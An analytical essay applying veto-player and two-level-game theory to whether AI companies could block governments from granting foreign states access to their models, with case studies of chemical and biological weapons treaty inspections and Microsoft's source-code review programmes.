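# Private AI developers as veto players when governments negotiate foreign access to AI models

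## How a company can block what its government offers

An advanced AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone with a copy can run, alter and study the model. In the countries that build the leading models, the file usually belongs to a company, so a government that wants to let a foreign state examine those models is offering something it does not own. The company may agree, refuse, or allow much less than the government intended.

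Such offers remain mostly hypothetical. The agenda that the United States and China had published by the autumn of 2026 covered exchanges on testing practice and a channel for incidents, not access to models. But states might want to go further, because looking at the other side's models is one way to check on each other. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states which cannot check on each other lose deals that both would like, and that better checking makes more deals possible.

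### Who holds the weights

In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they own or rent. Customers send questions over the internet and get answers without receiving the weights. Europe has fewer developers of this rank. The best known, Mistral AI in France, publishes the weights of some models but not others. China's leading developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are also companies, but many of their models are open-weight, meaning anyone may download the weights.

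Writing on how states could verify AI agreements tends to overlook the companies that own the models. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that governments will play a major role in big AI projects, and ask how the United States and China could check on each other. They write that testing a rival's model would require proof that it is the real one, protection for both sides' secrets, and tests that work. None of these measures helps if the developer refuses to give access to the model.

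### A ladder of access

Model access means what an outside examiner may do with a model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe three levels of access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With black-box access, the examiner sends questions and reads answers. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and the ability to retrain the model on the examiner's own data. White-box access gives the examiner full access to the model's internal workings, including its weights.

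The depth of access matters to the examiner because questions alone can cover only a small fraction of what anyone might ask a model, and so can miss hidden behaviour. Retraining the model can bring out abilities that the developer's safety training has suppressed. Depth also matters to the company because deeper access can expose more of the model. Even plain answers allow distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on them to gain some of the same abilities. Charnock and colleagues note that an examiner may be able to work out the model's size and design from its word probabilities, and that white-box access might allow an examiner to reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights. A developer can reduce the risk of reconstruction by letting examiners work only on its premises or through an interface to its own servers.

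For the purposes of bargaining, six levels are enough.

| Level | What the foreign examiner gets | Depth | What the company exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | None | Nothing |
| 1 | Test results only | None | Test methods, known weaknesses |
| 2 | Queries | Black-box | Answers that a rival could use for distillation |
| 3 | Queries plus retraining | Grey-box | Clues to the design, ways round the safeguards |
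| 4 | Supervised study of the weights | White-box | Possibly parts of the model |
| 5 | A copy of the weights | White-box, unsupervised | The model itself |

The ladder does not cover how long access lasts, so a company could agree to level 3 and then easily weaken it by shortening the time allowed. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

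### Veto players and two-level games

George Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. He mainly compared presidents, parliamentary chambers and coalition parties, but he allowed that others could be veto players too. These included powerful interest groups in their own policy areas and, in some countries, the representatives of firms and workers who settle wages jointly with the government. He left such players out of his broad comparison because they vary from issue to issue, but wrote that anyone doing a case study has to identify all of them.

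His first result is almost arithmetic. Adding a veto player can never enlarge the set of changes that would pass, because anything that four players all accept, any three of them accept too. Moving the players further apart does not enlarge it either. Tsebelis also set a strict test for who counts. Britain's upper house does not, since it can delay a bill but the lower house can overrule it in the end. On that test, a company that can hold up an inspection for six months and must then give way is not a veto player. (With AI models the line is less clean than with bills, because in six months the model under dispute may no longer be the one that anybody wants to see.)

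The concept of a veto player does not include the foreign government on the other side of a negotiation. Robert Putnam (1988) includes it in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, which describes a two-level game where a government negotiates with both another government and its own domestic interests. Each side has a win-set, meaning all the deals that its domestic actors would accept, and agreement is possible only where the two win-sets overlap.

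Acceptance at home, which Putnam calls ratification, need not involve a vote. His example is a debtor government that agrees an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund, only for labour unions to withhold the cooperation it needs. Ratification then fails even though no parliament has rejected the programme. A developer could block an agreement in the same way if its engineers never set up the examiner's accounts. The government would then break its promise because it could not deliver, which Putnam calls involuntary defection, as when Japan's prime minister Eisaku Sato failed to keep a promise on textiles to President Nixon. Foreign negotiators who expect this will demand more in return or will not sign.

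### A deal that fails, and three ways to revive it

Suppose that a rival state offers something in return for access, perhaps a look at its own models, and thinks anything below level 3 too shallow to be worth the trade. The government would grant up to level 4. The company would accept up to level 2. The levels each would agree to are then:

- rival: 3, 4, 5
- government: 1, 2, 3, 4
- company: 1, 2

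If the government could decide alone, the two governments could agree on level 3 or level 4. Once the company must also consent, the home side's win-set shrinks to levels 1 and 2. The rival will accept neither, so no deal is possible even though both governments want one.

A narrow win-set can help the government that has it. If the rival would settle for level 2, the negotiator can truthfully say that the company would block anything deeper, and so concede less than the level 4 the government was ready to grant. Putnam makes the general point that tight domestic constraints make a negotiator harder to pressure, until they leave no possible agreement and the talks fail.

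In an invented example, agreeing to level 3 gives the company a 2 per cent chance of leaking secrets worth $10 billion, which is an expected loss of $200 million. It also costs $20 million in staff time. In return, the company gets official goodwill and a better-tested product, which are worth $50 million to it. Agreeing would lose the company $170 million on balance, so it refuses.

Compensation is the simplest remedy. Any payment above $170 million raises the company's limit to level 3, which allows a deal at that level. But the payment has to reach the company. Putnam argues that a concession matters for how much it helps ratification, not for its total value to the nation. He recalls that President Carter's White House offered public works projects to win over wavering senators on the Panama Canal Treaty. Similarly, a tariff cut worth billions to American farmers would not compensate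 an AI developer.

Better secrecy can also win the company's agreement, by reducing its expected loss. If the chance of a leak falls to 0.2 per cent, the expected loss falls to $20 million and the total cost to $40 million, and the company agrees without payment. Charnock and colleagues think that developers can probably manage the risk of leaks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms, all of which are routine in other industries. But they have in mind evaluators whom a company could sue, and a lawsuit would not deter a foreign intelligence service. Scher and Thiergart suggest secure hardware that would run only code both sides had approved, but warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

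The government can also force a company to agree. A penalty of more than $170 million for refusing makes it cheaper to agree. If the government can take over the model, the company no longer has a veto, and level 4 also becomes possible again.

The example has one company, but real negotiations might involve several. Suppose three developers have limits of 2, 2 and 4. If the rival insists on seeing every leading model at the same depth, the lowest limit caps what the government can offer, and the deal fails. If the rival will accept access to any one leading model, the government can offer the third developer's, and the other two block access only to their own models.

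### When the state is the one that stops

In the reverse case, the company is content with level 5 because it publishes its weights anyway, but its government wants foreigners to have no more than level 2. The rival still asks for level 3, so again there is no deal. Because the government is now the obstacle, paying or protecting the company would not change the outcome.

When the roles are reversed and the government wants to stop at level 2, it has to act before the company publishes the model's weights, through a licence, an order or a quiet instruction, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a company can enforce the same limit by doing nothing. The closest example is China, where many developers publish weights and the government has proposed limits on foreign access. In Putnam's theory, the freer a government is from domestic pressure, the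 larger its win-set and the less believable its claim that domestic opposition limits what it can concede.

### Where a company's blocking power comes from

A company's power to block its government's offer is partly legal. The company owns the model's weights or lawfully controls them as a trade secret, and much of the related information is confidential business information, whose value depends on competitors not having it. An official who wants to show the weights or this information to a foreign state needs the company's consent or the legal power to act without it.

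Part of a company's power to block access is practical and would survive a court order, because often only the developer can run the model properly and explain what it does. An examiner may need a version without the safety training and with the filters switched off, and the software around the model can change its performance substantially even when the weights stay the same. The people who know these things are employees, who may have views of their own. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applied Tsebelis's concept of veto players to American military AI and counted government, managers and staff as the three players. His main case is Google, where some 3,000 employees signed a letter in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, and the company announced in June that it would not renew the contract. The Pentagon carried on with other contractors, so the staff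 had a veto over Google's participation but not over the policy.

A company can also use political influence to limit what its government offers. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. *The Closing Window* (2026), which favours restraints on AI development, predicts that AI companies will gain political and economic power and lobby against such restraints in a similar way. Unlike ownership, lobbying lowers the government's own limit, say from level 4 to level 2, before the talks begin. If the government then refuses a rival's request for more access, it is stating its own position, and the company has not formally refused anything.

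### Three questions for any case

Whether a company really held a veto in a given case depends on the answers to three questions.

1. Can the government deliver the access without the firm? If it has its own copy of the weights and people who can run them, or if another developer's model would satisfy the rival, the firm's refusal is an inconvenience.
2. What would compelling the firm cost in time and money? A power that exists on paper may take years of litigation to use, or may drive away the staff whose help the examiners need.
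3. Did the firm's position change the offer? There should be some sign that the government would have granted more without it.

The third question is the hardest to answer. Suppose the government's limit on the ladder is level 2, the same as the company's, and the rival asks for level 3. The talks would fail even without the company, because the government would refuse on its own, but if the company objects loudly, the failure can look like its veto. Under what Tsebelis calls the absorption rule, two veto players with identical positions count as one. A refusal that the government shares is therefore not evidence either way about whether the company had a veto, since the company might have held out even if the government had changed its mind.

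The analyst therefore has to find out separately what each party wanted, and official statements are a poor guide. Putnam warns that a negotiator may present a voluntary refusal as an involuntary one, and a government that never meant to open its models could use a developer's trade secrets as an excuse. Analysts can also miss influence that developers did have. Putnam notes that expecting rejection at home can end a negotiation before anyone formally rejects anything, so a government that drops level 3 from its draft because it knows the developers would refuse may leave no public trace of their influence. Ganghof (2003), reviewing research on veto players, separates studies that assume what the players want from studies that try to measure it. For access to AI models, measuring it would mean finding earlier drafts of an offer, or the limit a government stated before it consulted the companies.

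## Chemical and drug makers in two weapons treaties

Two weapons treaties show how hard it is to tell a company's veto from its government's own reluctance. In both cases, governments negotiated over sending foreign inspectors into private plants. American chemical makers helped to draft the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries signed in 1993, and then lobbied the Senate to ratify it. Their agreement roughly explains why those inspections went ahead. American drug makers objected to part of a similar scheme for the Biological Weapons Convention, and in July 2001 the United States rejected the whole scheme. But the government had its own reasons, which were probably enough for it to reject the scheme even without the drug makers' objections.

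### What the chemical makers asked for

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making, storing and using chemical weapons. Some products used in medicine and crop protection can be converted into weapons agents, so the treaty's body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), must inspect commercial plants. Its routine inspections check a plant's declared production. Challenge inspections follow an allegation by another member state and can take place at undeclared plants.

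Companies mainly feared that the treaty would expose their confidential business information. In January 1989 Will Carpenter of Monsanto, a leader of the industry's work on the treaty, said that chemical makers had already accepted that a good treaty would mean "significant losses of information that we consider confidential". The U.S. Senate's *Chemical Weapons Convention* records a hearing on 15 April 1997 at which Senator Jesse Helms, who opposed the treaty, quoted the remark to the industry. Frederick Webber, president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, replied that Carpenter had spoken midway through the negotiations and that the industry had since obtained the protection it needed.

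Webber said the association joined the drafting sessions, helped write the rules on inspection and record-keeping, and put them through repeated "live-fire tests". He had a stake in the matter, but William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official responsible for the inspections, also told the senators that the industry had worked with the government on the treaty for years and that his department had refined its forms after hearing from companies.

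The resulting rules were narrow. Reinsch expected about 2,000 American plant sites to file declarations, more than 90 per cent of them on a three-page form covering little more than the location and the general level of output. Webber estimated that about 200 sites would have both reporting and inspection duties. The Commerce Department expected to host about 40 routine inspections a year, of which no more than 20 in total would be at plants making the less dangerous chemicals. A company could also help prepare a facility agreement, which sets out in advance where inspectors may go and what they may see. Inspectors who leaked secrets would be personally liable.

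Some smaller firms objected. Kevin Kearns, whose business council represented family-owned manufacturers, told the committee that an inspection could cost a company between $10,000 and $500,000, which large firms could absorb but small ones could not. Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical worried that a visitor might learn his company's process from the layout and operating temperatures of its equipment. The Senate approved the treaty nine days later by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the two-thirds it needed. The "industry" support for the treaty therefore came from large producers, and the objections of some smaller ones did not prevent its approval.

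### Managed access, hour by hour

Under managed access, the inspected side may shield sensitive items so long as it still shows that it complies. The treaty's procedure for challenge inspections, in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, begins when a member state names the country, the size and type of site and the suspected violation. It can hold back the exact location until shortly before the inspectors travel. Neither the accusing state nor the accused may have a national on the team. After that there is a timetable:

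| Counted from the team's arrival in the country | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before | The OPCW tells the state which site the team will inspect |
| Within 12 hours | The state starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| Within 24 hours | The state accepts the boundary that the accuser drew round the site, or proposes another |
| Within 36 hours | The state brings the team to the boundary |
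| Within 108 hours | The state gives the team access inside |

The two sides can use the 72 hours between the last two steps to argue about the boundary. If they cannot agree, the state's version stands, but it must contain the whole area the accuser asked for, so the state cannot shrink the site. In the meantime, the inspectors watch the exits and may sample air, soil and waste water in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the boundary. Plants that have already declared themselves get less time. The team must reach the boundary within 24 hours, and the briefing before entry may last at most three hours.

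Inside the site, the inspectors and the state negotiate over each place and each activity. The state may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit the inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random. In exceptional cases it may admit only one inspector to a room. The state must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has hidden is unrelated to the alleged violation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a closed room from the doorway.

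For a chemical company the most valuable protection is probably the one on samples. Inspectors can use an instrument that separates a sample into its components and identifies them, which may reveal how a plant makes its product as well as what the product is. The state may restrict the analysis to whether chemicals on the treaty's lists are present or absent. The inspectors are then standing in the plant but receive something close to a yes or no. (On the ladder of access to AI models, that is nearer to level 1, test results only, than their physical presence suggests.)

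Trials of these methods led people to opposite conclusions. The chemical makers were satisfied with their own tests. Kathleen Bailey of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government weapons laboratory, told the senators about a mock inspection at a plant that made rocket propellant. Samples taken outside the building had revealed the ingredients and much about the process, all of it classified. Reinsch answered that the Defense Department had developed procedures for escorts to control what the instruments showed. Bailey replied that an inspector could secretly take a sample away and analyse it elsewhere. Opponents of the treaty generalised from such results. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), for example, argued that American trial inspections pointed to a loss of business secrets.

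The two sets of trials seem to have tested different things. The industry wanted to know whether its plants could operate under inspectors who followed the rules, while Bailey's example concerned what a determined spy could extract. Her evidence, from a military plant, shows that covering the machines indoors may not be enough, but it does not establish how often inspectors would cheat.

The annex gives the inspected state the right to shield things. A company has to rely on its government to use that right on its behalf, so the chemical makers also cared about what American law would contain.

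### When a secret leaks

The treaty covers what inspectors learn in a separate set of rules, the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. The organisation may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and must treat as confidential whatever the inspected state designates as such. The most sensitive plans and photographs can stay locked up at the plant. Inspection reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and in serious cases the director-general may waive an offender's immunity from prosecution. But the organisation itself is not liable for a breach by its staff, so a company whose process ended up with a competitor could not claim against it.

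Congress filled that gap in the implementing act of 1998, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces. A company can sue the United States for the loss of a trade secret to an inspector, and the government may not plead sovereign immunity, the rule that normally shields a state from lawsuits. The procedure has four steps:

1. The company gives a year's notice, during which the government must seek redress through diplomacy and other means.
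2. The company then has to make an initial case that an inspector or OPCW official disclosed or took its information without authorisation.
3. If the court accepts that case, the burden moves to the government to disprove it.
4. If the government loses and pays, it tries to recover the money from those responsible.

The last step imposes sanctions for at least ten years on a foreign inspector whose leak the United States has been held liable for, and on any foreign company that knowingly encouraged the leak. These sanctions include a ban on bank loans and the blocking of assets. A foreign government that knowingly encouraged a leak faces at least five years of sanctions, though the president can waive them.

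The AI company in the earlier invented example expected to lose $200 million from leaks and needed more than $170 million to agree. A right to compensation would therefore persuade it only if it expected to recover more than 85 per cent of its losses. That is a high share to expect, because the company must first notice the leak and then trace it to an inspector. One factor the court must weigh is whether the technology has appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection, and most victims could hope for little more proof than that.

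The act also limits the inspections. Unless the treaty requires otherwise, inspectors may not examine financial, pricing, personnel, research or patent data. An FBI agent accompanies every team. Employees of the environmental and workplace safety agencies may not take part, so companies need not fear that a weapons inspection will lead to a pollution fine. The owner decides who takes a sample, and no sample may go to a laboratory outside the United States.

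An owner may refuse entry "for any reason or no reason". If the inspection is routine, the government then asks a judge for an administrative warrant, which the judge must issue promptly if the paperwork shows that the plant and the visit meet the treaty's conditions. Refusing a routine inspection therefore only delays it, and the power to delay does not make the company a veto player by Tsebelis's test.

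The government needs a criminal warrant for a challenge inspection, based on probable cause, the same standard police must meet to search a house. Bailey argued at the hearing that the information in a foreign state's request would not meet that standard. Senator Joe Biden, who supported the treaty, agreed. So a company could probably have stopped a challenge inspection by refusing it, unless the government had evidence of its own. Bailey doubted that many companies would dare to refuse, because refusing would make them look guilty. Still, this is the closest either treaty comes to giving companies a veto, and it arose from constitutional limits on searches as well as lobbying.

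The president has a separate power to deny any inspection that may threaten national security. This power is hard to reconcile with the annex, which requires the state to provide access within 108 hours and lets it protect its secrets by managing that access. The power belongs to the government, so a company could only ask the president to use it, and only on national security grounds.

### Why the chemical makers lobbied for the treaty

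These protections explain why the industry could tolerate inspections, but it campaigned for them partly because of trade. Treaty members would have to stop trading certain chemicals with countries that stayed outside. In a letter quoted in *Business backs the CWC*, a collection of endorsements on the Federation of American Scientists website, Webber warned that American companies could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in overseas sales.

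The association's figures were shaky. It had first put the threatened exports at $600 million a year. Helms pointed out that it had later given an upper limit of $227 million, and that more than half of that was one pesticide sold largely to countries outside the treaty. Webber corrected the record, saying that the ban would affect $500 million to $600 million of imports and exports combined. Even if all of it had been exports, it would have been about 1 per cent of the industry's $60 billion a year. Webber said that the greater fear was of wider barriers. Germany had already announced new restrictions on trade with non-members from 29 April 1997, the day the treaty came into force.

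The treaty would take effect on that date whether or not the Senate approved it. Keeping the United States out would therefore have left American companies as outsiders, without restoring the conditions that existed before the treaty. In veto-player terms, the status quo that the companies might have defended was disappearing.

Trade cannot be the whole explanation, because the association had by then been working with the government on the treaty for close to 20 years. *Opting Out of the Iron Triangle* (Winzoski 2011) traces the industry's position back to the 1960s, when it lobbied against the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 ban on using chemical and biological weapons in war, and promoted more spending on chemical warfare. By the 1990s it had refused to produce a new type of chemical weapon for the army and was helping with the treaty. Winzoski attributes the change largely to the industry's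 wish to repair its reputation after several incidents, including the scandal over Agent Orange, a defoliant that American forces used in Vietnam.

The two explanations fit together reasonably well, since reputation accounts for the early cooperation and trade for the urgency in 1997. At the hearing, Helms raised a third motive, quoting Carpenter as hoping that an effective treaty might loosen export controls on the industry's products. Webber said that this was a distant prospect and denied wanting to abolish controls on weapons ingredients. All three motives involved benefits to the companies themselves, as Putnam's account of ratification would predict.

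### The drug makers and routine visits

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no verification system. Its members began negotiating a protocol to add one in 1995. Brugger reports in *U.S. BWC Protocol Policy Still Unclear With Talks Short on Time* that the chairman, Tibor Tóth, issued a compromise text in March 2001. Under this text, states would declare plants and laboratories capable of both peaceful and military work. Inspectors would investigate alleged violations, and would also visit declared sites where no violation was alleged, to check declarations or clear up questions about them.

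The drug makers objected only to visits that were not prompted by an alleged violation. In *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues (2000) compared the positions of the industry body PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists. Both supported yearly declarations and investigations of alleged violations, though they differed on details. The Federation considered visits without an alleged violation essential, while PhRMA thought their value did not justify the risk to companies' secrets and reputations.

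Bailey described to the Senate an incident that shows what the industry meant by reputation. The United States and Russia had exchanged visits to pharmaceutical plants, and the Americans suspected they had seen signs of weapons work. The Russians then visited an American drug company and told reporters outside that it was involved in making biological weapons. They said it in Russian, and the press did not report it. Biden replied that this was an argument for international teams, in which one country's inspectors could not simply retaliate.

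The joint paper also proposed conditions for an American law to implement the protocol. A plant's managers, not the government, would decide what inspectors could see. The company and the government would both have to approve any declaration about the company's plant, and there would be a procedure for settling disputes. These conditions went further than the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which the state manages access. If Congress had adopted them, a drug company would have had something like a veto over how much inspectors learned, but not over whether they visited.

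Trial visits might have shown whether the fears were justified. An American bill of November 1999, described in a note accompanying Klotz and colleagues' article, proposed a series of them in industry during and after the negotiations. But when the United States announced its position on the protocol 20 months later, it cited analysis but no trial results. The mock inspection at the propellant plant and the Russian visit offer some evidence, but the first took place at a military plant and the second was part of a two-country exchange, so neither tested the visits that the protocol proposed.

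### Did the industry kill the protocol?

By the last week of July 2001 the chairman's text had wide support. Pearson, Dando and Sims count statements on behalf of more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states in favour of using it as the basis for a decision (*The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*). On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that his government would not support the text, even with changes. The talks collapsed, as Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*.

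It is easy to argue that the industry was to blame. *Domestic frontier AI regulation*, discussed earlier, describes its lobbying against verification, and the official American objections closely resembled the industry's own. *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley, 2001) lists the exposure of business secrets among the main risks, alongside harm to national security. It explains that a plant's total capacity can reveal the size of a company's market and its likely profit, and that an ordinary layout of equipment can give a company a production advantage. It adds that even protective measures could do harm, since a company that covered many things might look as though it had something to hide.

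But Mahley mainly argued that the protocol would not work. Relatively few plants can make the ingredients of chemical weapons, and inspectors can recognise them, so an undeclared plant is suspicious. In biology, he said, the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and they kept changing. States would declare a nearly random selection of them, inspectors would visit a random selection of those, and most visits would go to countries unlikely to be cheating. As an invented example, if states declared a tenth of the relevant sites and inspectors visited a twentieth of those each year, a given site would have a 1 in 200 chance of a visit that year. Mahley added that his government had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and found that even these would not produce reliable information.

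The government also had objections that did not depend on the drug makers. It had its own secrets to protect. Mahley said the American biodefence programme was the most extensive of any country in the talks, so the United States had the most at risk. He thought the declarations in the draft did not protect this work sufficiently. Fuller declarations would have exposed it further. He also rejected other delegations' demands that existing export controls end once the protocol took effect.

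The strongest evidence that the drug makers' objection was not the only obstacle is that the government rejected more than PhRMA opposed. PhRMA objected to the disputed visits but had accepted the rest of the protocol in principle, so the government could have demanded a protocol without the visits. Instead, it rejected the entire approach and said that no redrafting would help.

Putnam's warning that negotiators may disguise their motives applies to official statements too, and a government that wanted to favour its drug companies would be unlikely to admit it. Informed people could also accept the facts about biology without reaching Mahley's conclusion. The introduction to his testimony to Congress two weeks earlier, Mahley (2001), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, reports former ambassador Leonard's view that finishing the protocol would serve American security despite its clear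 imperfections. Most of the other governments at the negotiations agreed with Leonard.

The industry may also have influenced the outcome less directly. Mahley acknowledged that the draft already contained elements that the United States had demanded. If fear for company secrets led American negotiators to weaken the visits over the years, the industry helped create the weakness for which the government later condemned the text. Mahley's claim that even the most intrusive inspections would fail counts against this possibility, if one believes it.

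The government would probably have rejected this text without any pressure from drug makers, whose objections gave it another argument for doing so. Under Tsebelis's absorption rule, the drug makers add no separate veto to the government's. The case does not show whether PhRMA could have stopped an administration that wanted the protocol. Firmer evidence would have to come from the policy review that preceded the announcement, such as a draft in which officials accepted the visits before they heard from the companies.

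### Why the two industries answered differently

The drug makers had not always opposed inspection treaties. FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* lists PhRMA and the main biotechnology association among the bodies that wanted the Senate to ratify the chemical treaty. Their positions on the two treaties may have been consistent. Routine chemical inspections would fall mostly on chemical makers. Bailey expected drug and biotechnology companies to meet inspectors mainly through challenge inspections, which an owner could resist until the government showed probable cause. PhRMA also accepted investigations of alleged violations under the biological protocol, but the protocol added the prospect of visits to drug companies that nobody had accused of a violation.

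Inspectors could have learned somewhat similar things in both industries. Dixie Chemical worried about equipment and temperatures, and Mahley about capacity and layout. The industries differed more in how easily someone could copy what an inspector carried away. A chemical sample may reveal a good deal about a process, but a competitor still has to build the plant and make the process work, whereas a living strain reproduces itself. According to the 1999 bill, a single bacterial strain can represent a large share of a company's investment, and losing it during an inspection could cost billions of dollars. A ban on sending samples abroad would reassure drug makers less, because a trace of the strain on a sleeve might be enough to reproduce it. The weights of an AI model resemble the strain because a copy of them is already the working product.

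The companies also stood to gain different things. Chemical makers could expect easier trade and a better reputation. Klotz and colleagues' list of what would win more support from drug makers includes protection for secrets and legal rights but no commercial benefit. Without a benefit to offset it, even a small risk of losing a valuable strain was a reason to object.

The drug makers also had less to lose by refusing than the chemical makers did. In 1997 the chemical treaty was going ahead with or without the United States, and its members were preparing to restrict trade with outsiders. In 2001 the other governments did not carry on without the Americans, so no protocol took effect that could penalise the companies that had disliked it. An offer of access to AI models between two governments would resemble the 2001 case. If either government withdraws, nothing takes effect, and a developer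 that resisted the offer loses nothing unless its own government decides to penalise it.

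## Software companies and foreign review of source code

Unlike the drug makers, which lost nothing by refusing inspectors, a software company that refused a foreign state could lose its sales there, and several large ones let foreign officials see their source code. Source code is the human-readable instructions that programmers write. A company normally keeps it secret and sells only a translated version that computers can run. It is the closest earlier parallel to model weights, because it is valuable, easy to copy and of interest to governments that fear hidden spying tools. The US government did not have to offer this access, because American companies made their own bargains with Russia and China. Washington objected later.

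### Microsoft opens Windows

Around 2000, Microsoft was struggling to win the trust of foreign governments. *How Microsoft conquered China* (Kirkpatrick, 2007) describes Chinese security officials who worried that their government and military depended on American software. Beijing's city government had begun installing Linux, a free rival to Windows whose code anyone can read.

In January 2003, Microsoft announced its Government Security Program, which let governments read the Windows source code for free (Microsoft, 2003). The company chose which governments could join. *Microsoft Opens Source Code to Some Governments* (Bekker, 2003) reports that Microsoft had identified about 60 eligible countries, judging them on their attitude to intellectual property and excluding any under an American embargo. Russia was among the first to sign, and China signed in February. The head of the Russian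 organization that signed said that the lack of source code had made his country's authorities less willing to use Microsoft products.

Officials logged in with a smart card to read the code online, Microsoft (2003) explained when it announced the Chinese agreement. They could follow the code in a debugger, a tool for examining software as it runs. ESJ's *Microsoft Opens Up Its Source Code* (2003) reported that they could not change the code or compile it into working software, but Kirkpatrick writes that governments could replace certain portions with their own software, and that this let China install its own encryption. Bill Gates told reporters in Beijing that the deal covered all of Windows, according to the news site OODA Loop, though Directions on Microsoft's *Government Access to Source Code Expanded* (2003) noted that governments had to visit the company's campus near Seattle to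 see the most sensitive parts.

A source code review laboratory opened in Beijing in September 2003. Microsoft's *China Information Technology Security Certification Center Source Code Review Lab Opened* (2003) lists seven Chinese organisations that gained access through it, including an institute of the security ministry and the security company Topsec. This access resembles level 4 (supervised study of the weights) on the ladder of access to AI models.

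Gates said that the deal would bring in no revenue. Microsoft's Chinese business grew anyway. Kirkpatrick estimated its 2007 sales at more than $700 million, and the company expected that year's sales to be three times those of 2004. But Microsoft had also cut its prices, stopped fighting piracy and opened a well-regarded research centre in Beijing, which Kirkpatrick calls the turning point. Most Chinese computers already ran Windows, usually in pirated copies. Opening the code therefore probably mattered most for sales to the state, and those gains did not last. The Standard's *Microsoft retreats in China* reports that, according to Microsoft, the Chinese government has accepted no foreign operating system as compliant with its 2017 purchasing rules. China accounted for 1.5 per cent of Microsoft's revenue in 2024, the same share that Kirkpatrick had estimated for 2007.

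American diplomats came to suspect that China had misused its access. The Register's *Chinese hackers 'slurped 50 MB of US gov email'* (2010) describes a leaked cable of June 2009, which noted that Topsec had employed a well-known hacker and warned that China might be using such companies to prepare attacks. The evidence was thin, since the cable dates the hacker's employment from June 2002 to March 2003 and Topsec signed up for access to the code six months later. Microsoft replied that governments read the code in a managed and audited environment.

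Microsoft continued the program. Vanian (2016), in *Here's One Way Microsoft Is Trying To Improve Relations in China*, reports that the company was about to open a "transparency center" in Beijing, where officials could run their own tools on its products. Neither the company's announcements nor these reports describe any attempt by Washington to stop the arrangement. TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, later offered the United States a similar review of its code.

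### China's bank rules

China soon tried to make such access compulsory. In two documents issued in September and December 2014, its banking regulator told banks to buy "secure and controllable" technology. The target was 75 per cent of banks' information technology by 2019 according to KPMG's *Cyber Security and the Impact on Banks in China* (2015), or 70 per cent according to Euro2day's *China eases back on plans to regulate bank technology*. According to Mozur's *New Rules in China Upset Western Tech Companies* (2015), suppliers would have to hand over source code, submit to audits and build back doors, or hidden means of access, into their products. Banks had to submit their plans by 15 March 2015 and begin carrying them out on 1 April.

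Foreign business groups protested China's bank technology rules in a January 2015 letter to the Communist Party's cybersecurity committee, led by Xi Jinping, according to China Economic Review's *New tech disclosure, compliance rules rile foreign firms in China*. The US government took up their case. The US Trade Representative discussed the rules in an annual review of trade agreements, and Akin Gump's *USTR Report Highlights Trade Concerns with China's Banking Opinions* reports that senior officials raised them with their Chinese counterparts. A Treasury official announced during Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew's visit to Beijing that China had agreed to a delay, according to South China Morning Post's *China suspends bank technology restrictions opposed by US*. The formal notice suspending the rules followed on 13 April, according to USITO's *CBRC "Secure & Controllable" Guidelines Officially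 Suspended*.

American pressure was probably not the only reason China suspended the bank technology rules. Gulf Times' *China suspends new bank tech rules after backlash* quotes the view that Chinese banks feared being blamed if domestic equipment failed. The regulator also promised to reissue the rules after amending them, so the companies had won only a delay.

The 2015 episode shows that the companies cared who set the terms, but it does not show what they could have done against Washington's wishes, because they and their government wanted the same thing. Microsoft had let Chinese officials read its code since 2003, yet in December 2016 it joined IBM and Intel in criticising a Chinese bill that would have required foreign companies to share code with inspectors, as Fortune (2017) reported. Under its own program, Microsoft decided what officials saw, where they saw it and what they could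 do with it, and a law could have taken those choices away.

### Banning the demand by treaty

The United States also tried to make demands for source code illegal under trade law. It helped negotiate the Trans-Pacific Partnership but left in January 2017, and the remaining eleven countries kept most of the text as the CPTPP. Its Article 14.17 forbids a member to require access to source code as a condition for importing, selling or using another member's software. The ban covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. It also allows companies to share code under commercial contracts, and governments to require changes that make software comply with their laws. Such a clause might still have allowed China's bank rules, since a government could plausibly call its banking system critical infrastructure.

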